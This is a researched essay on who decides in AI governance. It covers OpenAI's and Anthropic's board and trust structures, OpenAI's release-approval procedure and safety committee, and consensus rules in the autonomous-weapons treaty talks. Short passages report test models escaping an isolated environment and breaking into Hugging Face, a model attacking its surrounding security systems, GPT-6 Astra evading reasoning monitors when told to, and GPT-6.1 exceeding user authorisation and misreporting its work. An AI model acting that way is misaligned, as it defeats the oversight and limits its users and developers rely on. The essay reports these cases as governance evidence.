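If only one of the foundation's nine directors is not on the company's board, any majority on the company's board is also a majority at the foundation, so the foundation can never overrule it. If two are not on the company's board, the three directors who lose a 4–3 vote at the company can join those two and win 5–4 at the foundation. If the foundation had eight directors, two of them not on the company's board, the losing side could get only a 4–4 tie there.

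Two boards with nearly the same members are unlikely to deadlock against each other, but their agreement gives outsiders little assurance that anyone independent has checked the company's decision.

Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have relationships that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides whether a director's relationships disqualify them. An independent director can also sit on the foundation's board, so this clause does not separate the foundation from the company.

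OpenAI defends the structure by arguing that the foundation and the company share one mission, and that the foundation's directors owe their duties to that mission and the public. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on those duties. When deciding safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the OpenAI Foundation's control of the business illusory in October 2025, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on it. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is a possible counterexample, but it lasted only five days.

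In September 2026 OpenAI announced a board seat for Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's trustees in 2023. His appointment could not by itself fulfil clause 14, which refers to a director already serving in October 2025.

### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders thought this legal form was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form allows directors to consider the public but makes them accountable only to stockholders. The founders therefore gave an outside body the right to elect some directors through a special class of stock, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

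By late 2023 the trust had elected one of Anthropic's five directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. Asked whether the trust really elects a majority, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda". By October one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats.

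The trust can also remove the directors it elects. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carried a *Wall Street Journal* report, the trust can stop company decisions, which would give it a veto. But NDTV Profit found only a power to influence decisions through the choice of directors in the prospectus.

Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees. According to loops, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company when choosing them. The election rule quoted in loops mentions a vote but no threshold. The trust agreement, which could specify one, was not public in early October 2026.

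Control of the trust and the company's board could depend on the missing voting threshold. If three votes out of five are enough, three trustees can choose four directors, who can outvote the rest of the board. The same three trustees could also remove all opposition within a year by declining to re-elect the other two. If the trust needs unanimity, one trustee can keep in office a director whom the other four want to replace.

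Deadlock among the trustees could also help the chief executive. If they could not agree on a fourth director, he could decide tied board votes, at least under the rules in force before the listing.

### The founders' share

The trust was the main source of control in the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus. A later draft added a single share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic made the arrangement public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

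There are five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
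| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No ordinary votes |

Classes F and A together elect the other three directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, hold two of those seats. The founders' share cannot elect the trust's four directors.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If founders leave, fewer will be enough. The share begins to lose its special power only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain, so with three left, two could direct 50.1% of the votes.

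A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If one left, the other six could split 3–3. According to The Legal 500, the founders' share is then voted in the same proportions as all the other votes. The result is the same as if the founders' share did not exist. For example, if 60% of the other votes support a candidate for director, 60% of the founders' share also goes to that candidate, who wins with 60% overall.

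This default gives the founders a reason to agree, because disagreement transfers their control to other shareholders. But it may give three founders who expect investors to take their side a reason not to compromise, since they can win by refusing. The founders would still vote their own Class A stock. Based on Financial Express' figures, each holds about 3.2% of that class after the sale, so six of them would cast about 19% of its votes, and other investors could decide the result.

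Anthropic argues that the seven are especially well placed to protect its mission. It also warned investors that their interests may differ from those of the trust and the founders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own, so they could sell some stock, up to the limit on sales, and keep the same control. Anthropic also left Benjamin Mann out of the group in its prospectus, although it acknowledges there that people often call him a co-founder.

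The role of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, in choosing directors is another possible conflict of interest. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but a company with a controlling holder can claim an exemption. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The trust can still elect its own four directors.

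Once the founders' share ends, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms. Shareholders who wanted a different board would then have to win elections in at least two separate years.

### Whether the trust can be overruled

The trust's independence also depends on who can change it. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This was a safeguard against bad trustees, but it could also let investors remove good ones. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

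Before the listing, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock, so conversion offered no way around the trustees. loops inferred that any power to override the trust had to be in the unpublished agreement.

The new share classes appear to change who can do this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would vote through Class E, where their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Class E expires when the founders' share does, so on this reading the trust will have more power after most of the founders have left. He also doubts that the trust is a safety body, and thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance.

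After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Her view has become more persuasive as the trust has gained seats. In 2023 its one appointee could not have outvoted the other four directors. If all seven seats are filled, its four appointees can outvote the other three, and boards normally decide whether to dismiss a chief executive. They would still need the cooperation of a staff that includes all seven founders. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, but if thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees and founders could vote to overrule the trust and then replace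 the directors it had chosen.

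## Who approves a release inside AI companies

At OpenAI, staff several levels below the directors test a model, an internal group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides whether to release it. A committee of the foundation's board can intervene. The evidence on this process comes from AI companies and consists mostly of written rules about who may decide, so outsiders seldom learn who made a particular decision.

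### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". For biological weapons, a model is High if it could help a novice make a known weapon and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

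A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can first ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
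3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

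A split cannot deadlock the advisory group, because its chair makes any final decision the group needs. The chief executive could therefore receive the same recommendation from a narrowly divided group as from a unanimous one. The group must give its reasons, but the published procedure doesn't require it to report how many members were for and against.

Management appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. A member who often recommends delaying launches therefore needs the managers behind those launches to reappoint her if she is to serve a second term.

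### The chief executive's decision

Management can also decide without the advisory group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging debate. If the group asked for a third round of tests, the chief executive could release the model anyway. A slow or divided group therefore cannot hold up an urgent decision, but it is also up to management whether to act on the group's requests for more evidence.

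Some of the framework's rules are meant to limit the chief executive's choice as well. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. These rules resemble an automatic veto, but the chief executive decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and OpenAI writes the standard for ending a halt.

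The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. A model that failed OpenAI's rules could therefore pass them later, even if OpenAI's assessment of its danger had not changed.

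In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet new laws in California and the EU. It does not change the procedure for release decisions, but it makes the board of an Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risks in the EU. By August the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the procedure may have changed since.

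### Approving a release and halting one

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board and can intervene after management has decided. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the committee's powers. Under Clause 9, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Clause 11 gives it authority to require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.

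If the committee cannot agree, the model stays unreleased when release requires the committee's approval, but ships when the committee only has the power to halt the release.

The committee had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Suppose each member independently favours release with probability 0.8, as in the calculation for seven members.

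| Votes needed, out of four | Models released, if the committee must approve | Models released, unless the committee halts them |
|---|---|---|
| Three (a majority) | 82% | 97% |
| Four (unanimity) | 41% | 99.8% |

Even under a simple majority rule, a 2–2 split would cause deadlock. Such a split has a 15% chance here and accounts for the whole gap in the first row. Giving the chair a casting vote would prevent this deadlock and let the chair approve or halt a release with the support of one colleague.

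The public doesn't know which of these rules applies. The memorandum contains no threshold, quorum or tie rule, and the committee keeps its proceedings confidential. The approval right rests on a separate contract between the foundation and the company. OpenAI agreed to give that contract to the Attorney General.

The strength of the approval right is also unclear. Clause 9 requires it to be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, but OpenAI's earlier descriptions of that practice do not mention a right of approval. In 2024 the committee and the full board shared the authority to delay launches. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, but the board holds the power to reverse those decisions.

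The clause therefore has at least two plausible readings. The company may need the committee's approval before it launches each major model, so a tie would stop the launch. Or it may only have to show the committee its plans and can launch unless the committee objects, so a tie would not stop it. The Delaware Department of Justice also reviewed the reorganisation, and the commitments listed in its *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include the power to halt releases but no right to approve them.

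The committee's power to halt a release is clearer. The committee doesn't have to prove that a model broke a rule, so it can act on a danger that the framework's authors did not foresee. It could also stop a release that became possible only because OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to match a competitor. But it has to find out about a problem and agree on what to do before the launch. The memorandum helps it find out about problems by giving its chair, Zico Kolter, all the information that the company's board regularly receives, plus anything extra that the board receives on AI safety and security.

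Clause 11 refers to halting releases, but a model can do damage before its release. CBS News reported that in summer 2026 two models OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Clause 9 covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so the committee can probably intervene in training and testing too. The contract, which is unpublished, may specify how it can do so.

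The foundation must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his permission. If he thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement, he can take the dispute to a court in San Francisco.

### What is known of the committee's record

In September 2024 the committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI was then launching, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Until he left the committee that year, Sam Altman, the chief executive, belonged to the body that reviewed his own company's launches.

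Kolter told O'Brien in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the memorandum's "require", though he may not have had the legal text in mind. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing confidentiality.

A record of no halted releases would be hard to interpret. Managers who expect a strict committee to refuse a model may fix it before submitting it, so a powerful committee might never need to halt anything. A committee that approves whatever management proposes would have the same record. The number of releases changed after committee review would be more informative, because a strict committee should require at least some changes.

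OpenAI could publish that number without revealing how its models work, just as the US biosecurity board published its 12–6 vote on a bird-flu paper while the details of the research were still secret. The memorandum requires OpenAI's company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and that report would be an obvious place for the number.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Company leaders brief the committee on their own safety tests, and without staff to check those briefings, members would have trouble spotting a test the company had left out. Calvin added that the commitments could still turn out to be only words on paper.

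### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced on 28 September that it would hold back the next version. These are the company's best-documented release decisions since the memorandum, but the documents explain the reasons for them much better than they identify who made them.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. After the Hugging Face breach, which involved other models, the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August.

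On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model is Critical and the company has not yet specified suitable safeguards. Because OpenAI announced the rating and the safeguards together, the public never saw Astra in that position. OpenAI had already slowed parts of the work because it thought Astra might reach Critical. Still, the timing shows that the halt depends heavily on who assigns the rating and when.

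The test results left room for disagreement. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra had more control over that reasoning than Sol did, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

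One reviewer could reasonably approve Astra because it behaved better than Sol, while another could object because OpenAI would have more trouble noticing if Astra stopped behaving well. A committee of four could easily have split on this, so it matters who had the final say.

OpenAI's two announcements use "we" and don't identify the person or committee that made the decision. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, answered reporters' questions on launch day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. They spoke for the company, but that doesn't show that they made the decision. If OpenAI followed its April 2025 procedure, the chief executive or a delegate approved the release after hearing from the advisory group. The safety committee may have voted for the release or only chosen not to object.

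### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. She told CBS News of problems with how the model reported its work to users, in addition to its failure to stay within what they had authorised. The trade-off was that a model that is too cautious about its instructions may give up when a task gets difficult. Beaumont reported that the concerns came from the company's researchers.

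This suggests that management and its safety staff made the decision, but the committee could have demanded the delay in private. The stated problem was the model's behaviour, not a new level of dangerous ability, so the risk thresholds might well have permitted release. Clause 11 lets the committee halt a model in that situation, but the chief executive can also hold one back for any reason, so the stated problem doesn't show which of them decided.

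On 17 November, seven weeks after announcing the delay, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the next versions of Astra and Sol. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not to name the people who recommended or opposed them.

The GPT-6.1 decision shows that OpenAI can stop a model it has already trained, at some commercial cost. But there is no public example of the committee opposing a launch that management wanted, which is the case its powers are meant for.

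### A safety board shared by two companies

OpenAI has also shared approval of its models with Microsoft, through a joint Deployment Safety Board whose procedures the two companies set up in 2021 (Microsoft, 2023). Before a model's release, the board reviewed detailed records of its risks, how staff had measured them and what they had done about them. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

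If a release needs agreement from both OpenAI and Microsoft, each holds a veto. They may notice different problems, because OpenAI knows more about how it trained the model and Microsoft knows more about the products that will use it. But both make money from a launch, so the second veto adds less protection than one held by someone with nothing to gain from the launch.

The joint board also reviewed only some models. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a further product. If a model fell below those levels, or if nobody recognised that it had reached them, the board did not review it and the veto had no effect.

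The example of the two reviewers from the comparison of approval rules shows how much this matters. Each independently approves 60% of dangerous models, so 36% are approved when both must agree. The table assumes that the company releases every model it doesn't send to them, and that those models are no more or less dangerous than the rest.

| Share of dangerous models that reach the two reviewers | Dangerous models released, out of 100 |
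|---|---|
| All | 36 |
| Three-quarters | 52 |
| Half | 68 |
| A quarter | 84 |

A single reviewer who saw every model would let through 60. Two veto holders who see only half of the models therefore do worse than one reviewer who sees them all, and they need to see at least 62.5% to do as well. They would do even worse if the company tended to send them the models it expected them to approve.

This can happen even when a company acts in good faith. Engineers may see a new version as a minor update, or a product team may think that a small trial doesn't count as a release. The people who make these judgements usually also want to launch.

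### Who decides whether a model needs review

OpenAI's framework is meant to close some of these gaps. It requires a new assessment when a change in how people can use a model makes the old reports out of date. Publishing the model's weights or letting customers retrain the model could have that effect. Smaller updates need an assessment only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, which somebody has to notice first. In doubtful cases, an advisory group whose members are appointed by management decides whether the framework applies.

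The same weakness could affect the Safety and Security Committee. In 2024 OpenAI promised to brief it on "major model releases", but did not define "major" in the announcement. If management decides which releases are major, it can also decide when the committee has something to vote on. A rule that let any member call a meeting about any model would be harder to get around, provided members heard about the model in time.

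Management also makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, after a recommendation from the advisory group. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would approve a new framework with clear criteria for launches. Under the rules OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the new laws, the committee receives material updates "for oversight". The documents cover different sets of rules, so OpenAI may not have weakened the committee's role. But if the committee can only comment on updates, management could change which models need a full review without the committee's agreement, and the committee would have to rely on its power to halt individual releases.

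Microsoft also put executives in charge of its own decisions. After the joint board reviewed a model, the company separately reviewed each product that used it. Difficult questions went to a Responsible AI Council, which the company's president and chief technology officer co-chaired. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the council consisted of company employees, so it could settle disputes between departments but could not independently check the executives who led it.

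Microsoft's separate product review gave the company a second chance to catch problems. Before launching Bing Chat, a chatbot that used GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model with OpenAI and then tested the chatbot. It opened the chatbot to a limited group first so that it could fix problems before more people had access. A divided committee may find a limited trial easier to accept than a full launch. But if only the first stage needs approval, members who agreed to a small trial may get no vote on the full launch.

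## Consensus among states and in international AI bodies

States negotiating a treaty have no higher authority to settle their disagreements, unlike a committee inside an AI company, where the chief executive can usually decide. Many treaty conferences act only by consensus. The longest-running example in AI is the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human approval.

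### The autonomous weapons talks up to 2021

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would fail 72% of the time. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003. He works for Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

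Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group also works by consensus, so a state that opposes a text can block it there and again when the parties meet.

By the review conference of December 2021, 40 countries had called for new law, and dozens more had backed the idea through regional groups. Human Rights Watch (2021), which co-founded the campaign for a treaty, blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping the conference from opening negotiations. The parties instead told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings in 2022. The United States had proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but that won little support.

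States blocked informal consultations as well as new law. Ireland proposed such consultations on incendiary weapons, but opposition from Russia and Cuba was enough to prevent them. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained afterwards that some countries had abused the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

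### What the experts agreed and what they cut

In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate. The group was to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. This let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted guidelines work on the same text.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the process at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group met formally for 30 days and worked from a draft that he revised as delegations commented. It adopted its report by consensus that month. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, something the American delegate said the group had long been unable to do. It also affirms that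 armed forces need human judgement and control to comply with the law of war.

Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the text at the end, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable. It also refers only to the law of war, while earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

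Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Late demands are powerful under consensus because the other states have no time left to find another compromise and must choose between a weaker text and none. In den Bosch had told the same meeting that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. Both accounts can be true, since a state that cares most about predictable weapons lost much of what it wanted, while one that mainly wanted an agreed description of the weapons got it.

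### The review conference of November 2026

At the next review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and planned to take five years to write them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise, with a draft protocol by 2028.

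On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, urged the parties to start negotiations. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted no, and China abstained. Løvold quotes the resolution as calling for negotiations on "an instrument". That could mean guidelines, so the 163 votes overstate support for a binding treaty.

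The conference opened on 16 November and stalled the same day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. With no agenda in place, the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, held the talks in private for much of the week. Russia's objections had also disrupted the 2024 annual meeting, forcing the parties to hold it informally, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

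Shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called the agreement a missed opportunity.

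The mandate is a case of dilution, because the seven countries proposed negotiating a protocol, but the agreement was to develop something that may turn out to be voluntary. The same conference also deadlocked when procedural disputes prevented the parties from reviewing how states apply the existing convention, which is the purpose of a review conference.

### Who objected to what

News reports often describe a single dispute over "binding rules", but the states disagreed about at least four things.

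| Question | Known objections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can observers take part in the debate? | Russia, with no other state backing its demand | Mostly closed talks and no formal review of the convention |
| Should the parties open negotiations? | Russia most openly | The group will "elaborate" an instrument |
| Must the instrument be binding? | Russia, the United States and Israel; accounts of other states differ | Undecided until 2028 |
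| How long should the work take? | The United States wanted five years; campaigners wanted one | Two years |

On the third question, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, names only the three states in the table. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, a Romanian summary of an article in *The Guardian*, adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to those that preferred a non-binding deal. But IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

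France's statement at the September meeting may explain the confusion. Its delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but did not say the instrument had to be binding, and offered to work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. A reporter could fairly count France on either side. At the same meeting, Britain, Japan and South Korea asked for the work to continue under the convention, and none of them called for a treaty.

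It is also unclear whether Russia was alone on the second question. A diplomat told reporters that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). But the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

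Consensus makes such claims hard to check because once one state has objected, others that dislike the proposal can stay silent and avoid blame. But in the General Assembly vote in October, the United States and Israel had to vote no publicly, alongside Russia.

A lower threshold would probably have changed the outcome. Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they would make up 77% of its members. In September, six of the 76 states then calling for negotiations were not parties. If the 98 also included six non-parties, the share would be 72%, enough for a two-thirds rule but not for a three-quarters rule. Some governments might also have voted differently from how they spoke, since supporting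 a treaty carries little risk when another state is sure to block it.

### Whether a treaty needs the military powers

The main defence of consensus is that it keeps the countries that have autonomous weapons in the talks. India made this argument in September, and South Korea said that rules would be practical and effective only if all major states took part. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, but it too warned against moving the talks elsewhere. A ban accepted only by countries without autonomous weapons would not restrain the countries that have them. The experts' report may be weak, but Russia and the United States both accepted it.

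Critics reply that a state can stay in the talks to prevent a treaty. The default outcome favors such a state, because without a protocol there are no special limits on these weapons, only the ordinary law of war, and countries can keep developing them while the Geneva talks continue.

Even a government that prefers this default would lose its veto if the others gave up and wrote a treaty elsewhere. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. Agreeing to two more years of work keeps the subject where Russia has a veto, which may be why it accepted any mandate, though its delegates have not given that reason.

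States have got around this kind of deadlock before by negotiating treaties outside the convention, as they did to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners argued in 2021 that willing countries could again agree first and then put pressure on the rest, an approach that Stern said had largely worked for landmines. Talks could also start in the General Assembly, where no single state could block them.

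The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, however, and the landmine ban has lost members. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia could still use. A ban on autonomous weapons could run into the same problems. It would also be harder to check, since a drone that picks its own targets can look identical to one with a human operator.

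### Texts that governments do not edit

An international body can avoid deadlock over wording by assigning the drafting to people who don't need every government's agreement. Three AI bodies do this in different ways.

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. The writers and their chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, then decide what the report contains. A government can argue against a finding but cannot force them to remove it.

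The European Union had independent chairs write its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on the text but not vote on it. The chairs published the final version in July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. They worked much faster than the EU's committee on AI standards, which decides by consensus, although a code can be less detailed than a technical standard.

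This method still requires agreement, because companies can choose whether to sign. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But a company that refuses must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. It therefore gains less by refusing than the advertisers gained by leaving the Do Not Track talks, after which they could carry on as before.

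The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but it did vote on the members in February 2026, approving the list by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under the weapons convention's consensus rule, either country could have blocked the list and left the panel without members.

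In climate science, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, normally by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which makes it hard for a government to insert a false claim, but a government can still get true claims deleted. In one 2014 summary, for example, governments removed figures that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries. The material stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit in this way.

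Line-by-line approval is slow, but governments that have accepted every sentence find it harder to dispute the science later. The AI Safety Report can state unwelcome findings more bluntly, but governments can ignore it more easily. Because AI changes so quickly, there is a good case for letting scientists publish first and asking governments to agree only on how to respond to the findings.

### How an international AI authority might vote

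Some proposals would go further and create an international authority that could license or limit large AI models. No such body exists, so evidence about how it might make decisions comes from organisations in other fields. Forethought's survey includes bodies whose members have equal votes, bodies with weighted votes such as the IMF, and the UN Security Council, where five members have a veto.

A hypothetical authority with ten members makes the differences easier to see. Two large states each have 35% of the world's AI computing power, and eight smaller states have 3.75% each. Under weighted voting, each state's vote is proportional to its share.

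| Rule | Smallest group that the two large states need to pass a rule | Can the eight small states pass a rule without them? | Who can block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, seven of ten needed | Five small states | Yes | Nobody |
| Weighted votes, 60% needed | Nobody else | No | Nobody |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds needed | Nobody else | No | Each large state |
| Weighted votes, 75% needed | Two small states | No | Each large state |
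| Consensus | All eight small states | No | Every state |

Under equal votes, the small states could impose limits on the two countries that build most of the AI systems. Those two would probably refuse to join, or would leave after losing an important vote. Weighted votes give them a reason to stay, but with a two-thirds threshold the two could pass any rule they agreed on without other states' votes. Raising the threshold to 75% would require them to win over at least two other states, without giving any small state a veto. Shares of computing power change, so the authority would need a rule for updating the weights. The IMF's trouble in changing its quotas suggests that a state about to lose its veto will use it to block the update.

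A 2025 proposal for "hardware-enabled guarantees" would build the voting rule into the hardware. A secure device on each AI chip would allow only computations that satisfied agreed rules, and it would accept changes to those rules only if enough states digitally signed them. The proposal compares giving this power to a few states with a *k*-of-*n* vote, in which any *k* of the *n* members can approve a change.

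If *k* of *n* members must sign a change, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it by refusing. One refusal is enough when two states must both sign, and four are needed when seven of ten members must sign. The larger group also protects better against theft, because an attacker would have to steal seven signing keys instead of two to change the rules. But seven members could change the rules against the wishes of a country that had bought most of the chips.

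In the weapons talks, deadlock leaves countries without new limits. In such a system, the chips would go on enforcing the last set of rules, so a state that wanted looser limits would need the agreement of others. If the permission to run large computations expired every year, a deadlock would stop those computations altogether. That would put great pressure on everyone to agree, but it would also let a single veto holder threaten to shut down the others' chips.

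### Agreeing on texts before a crisis

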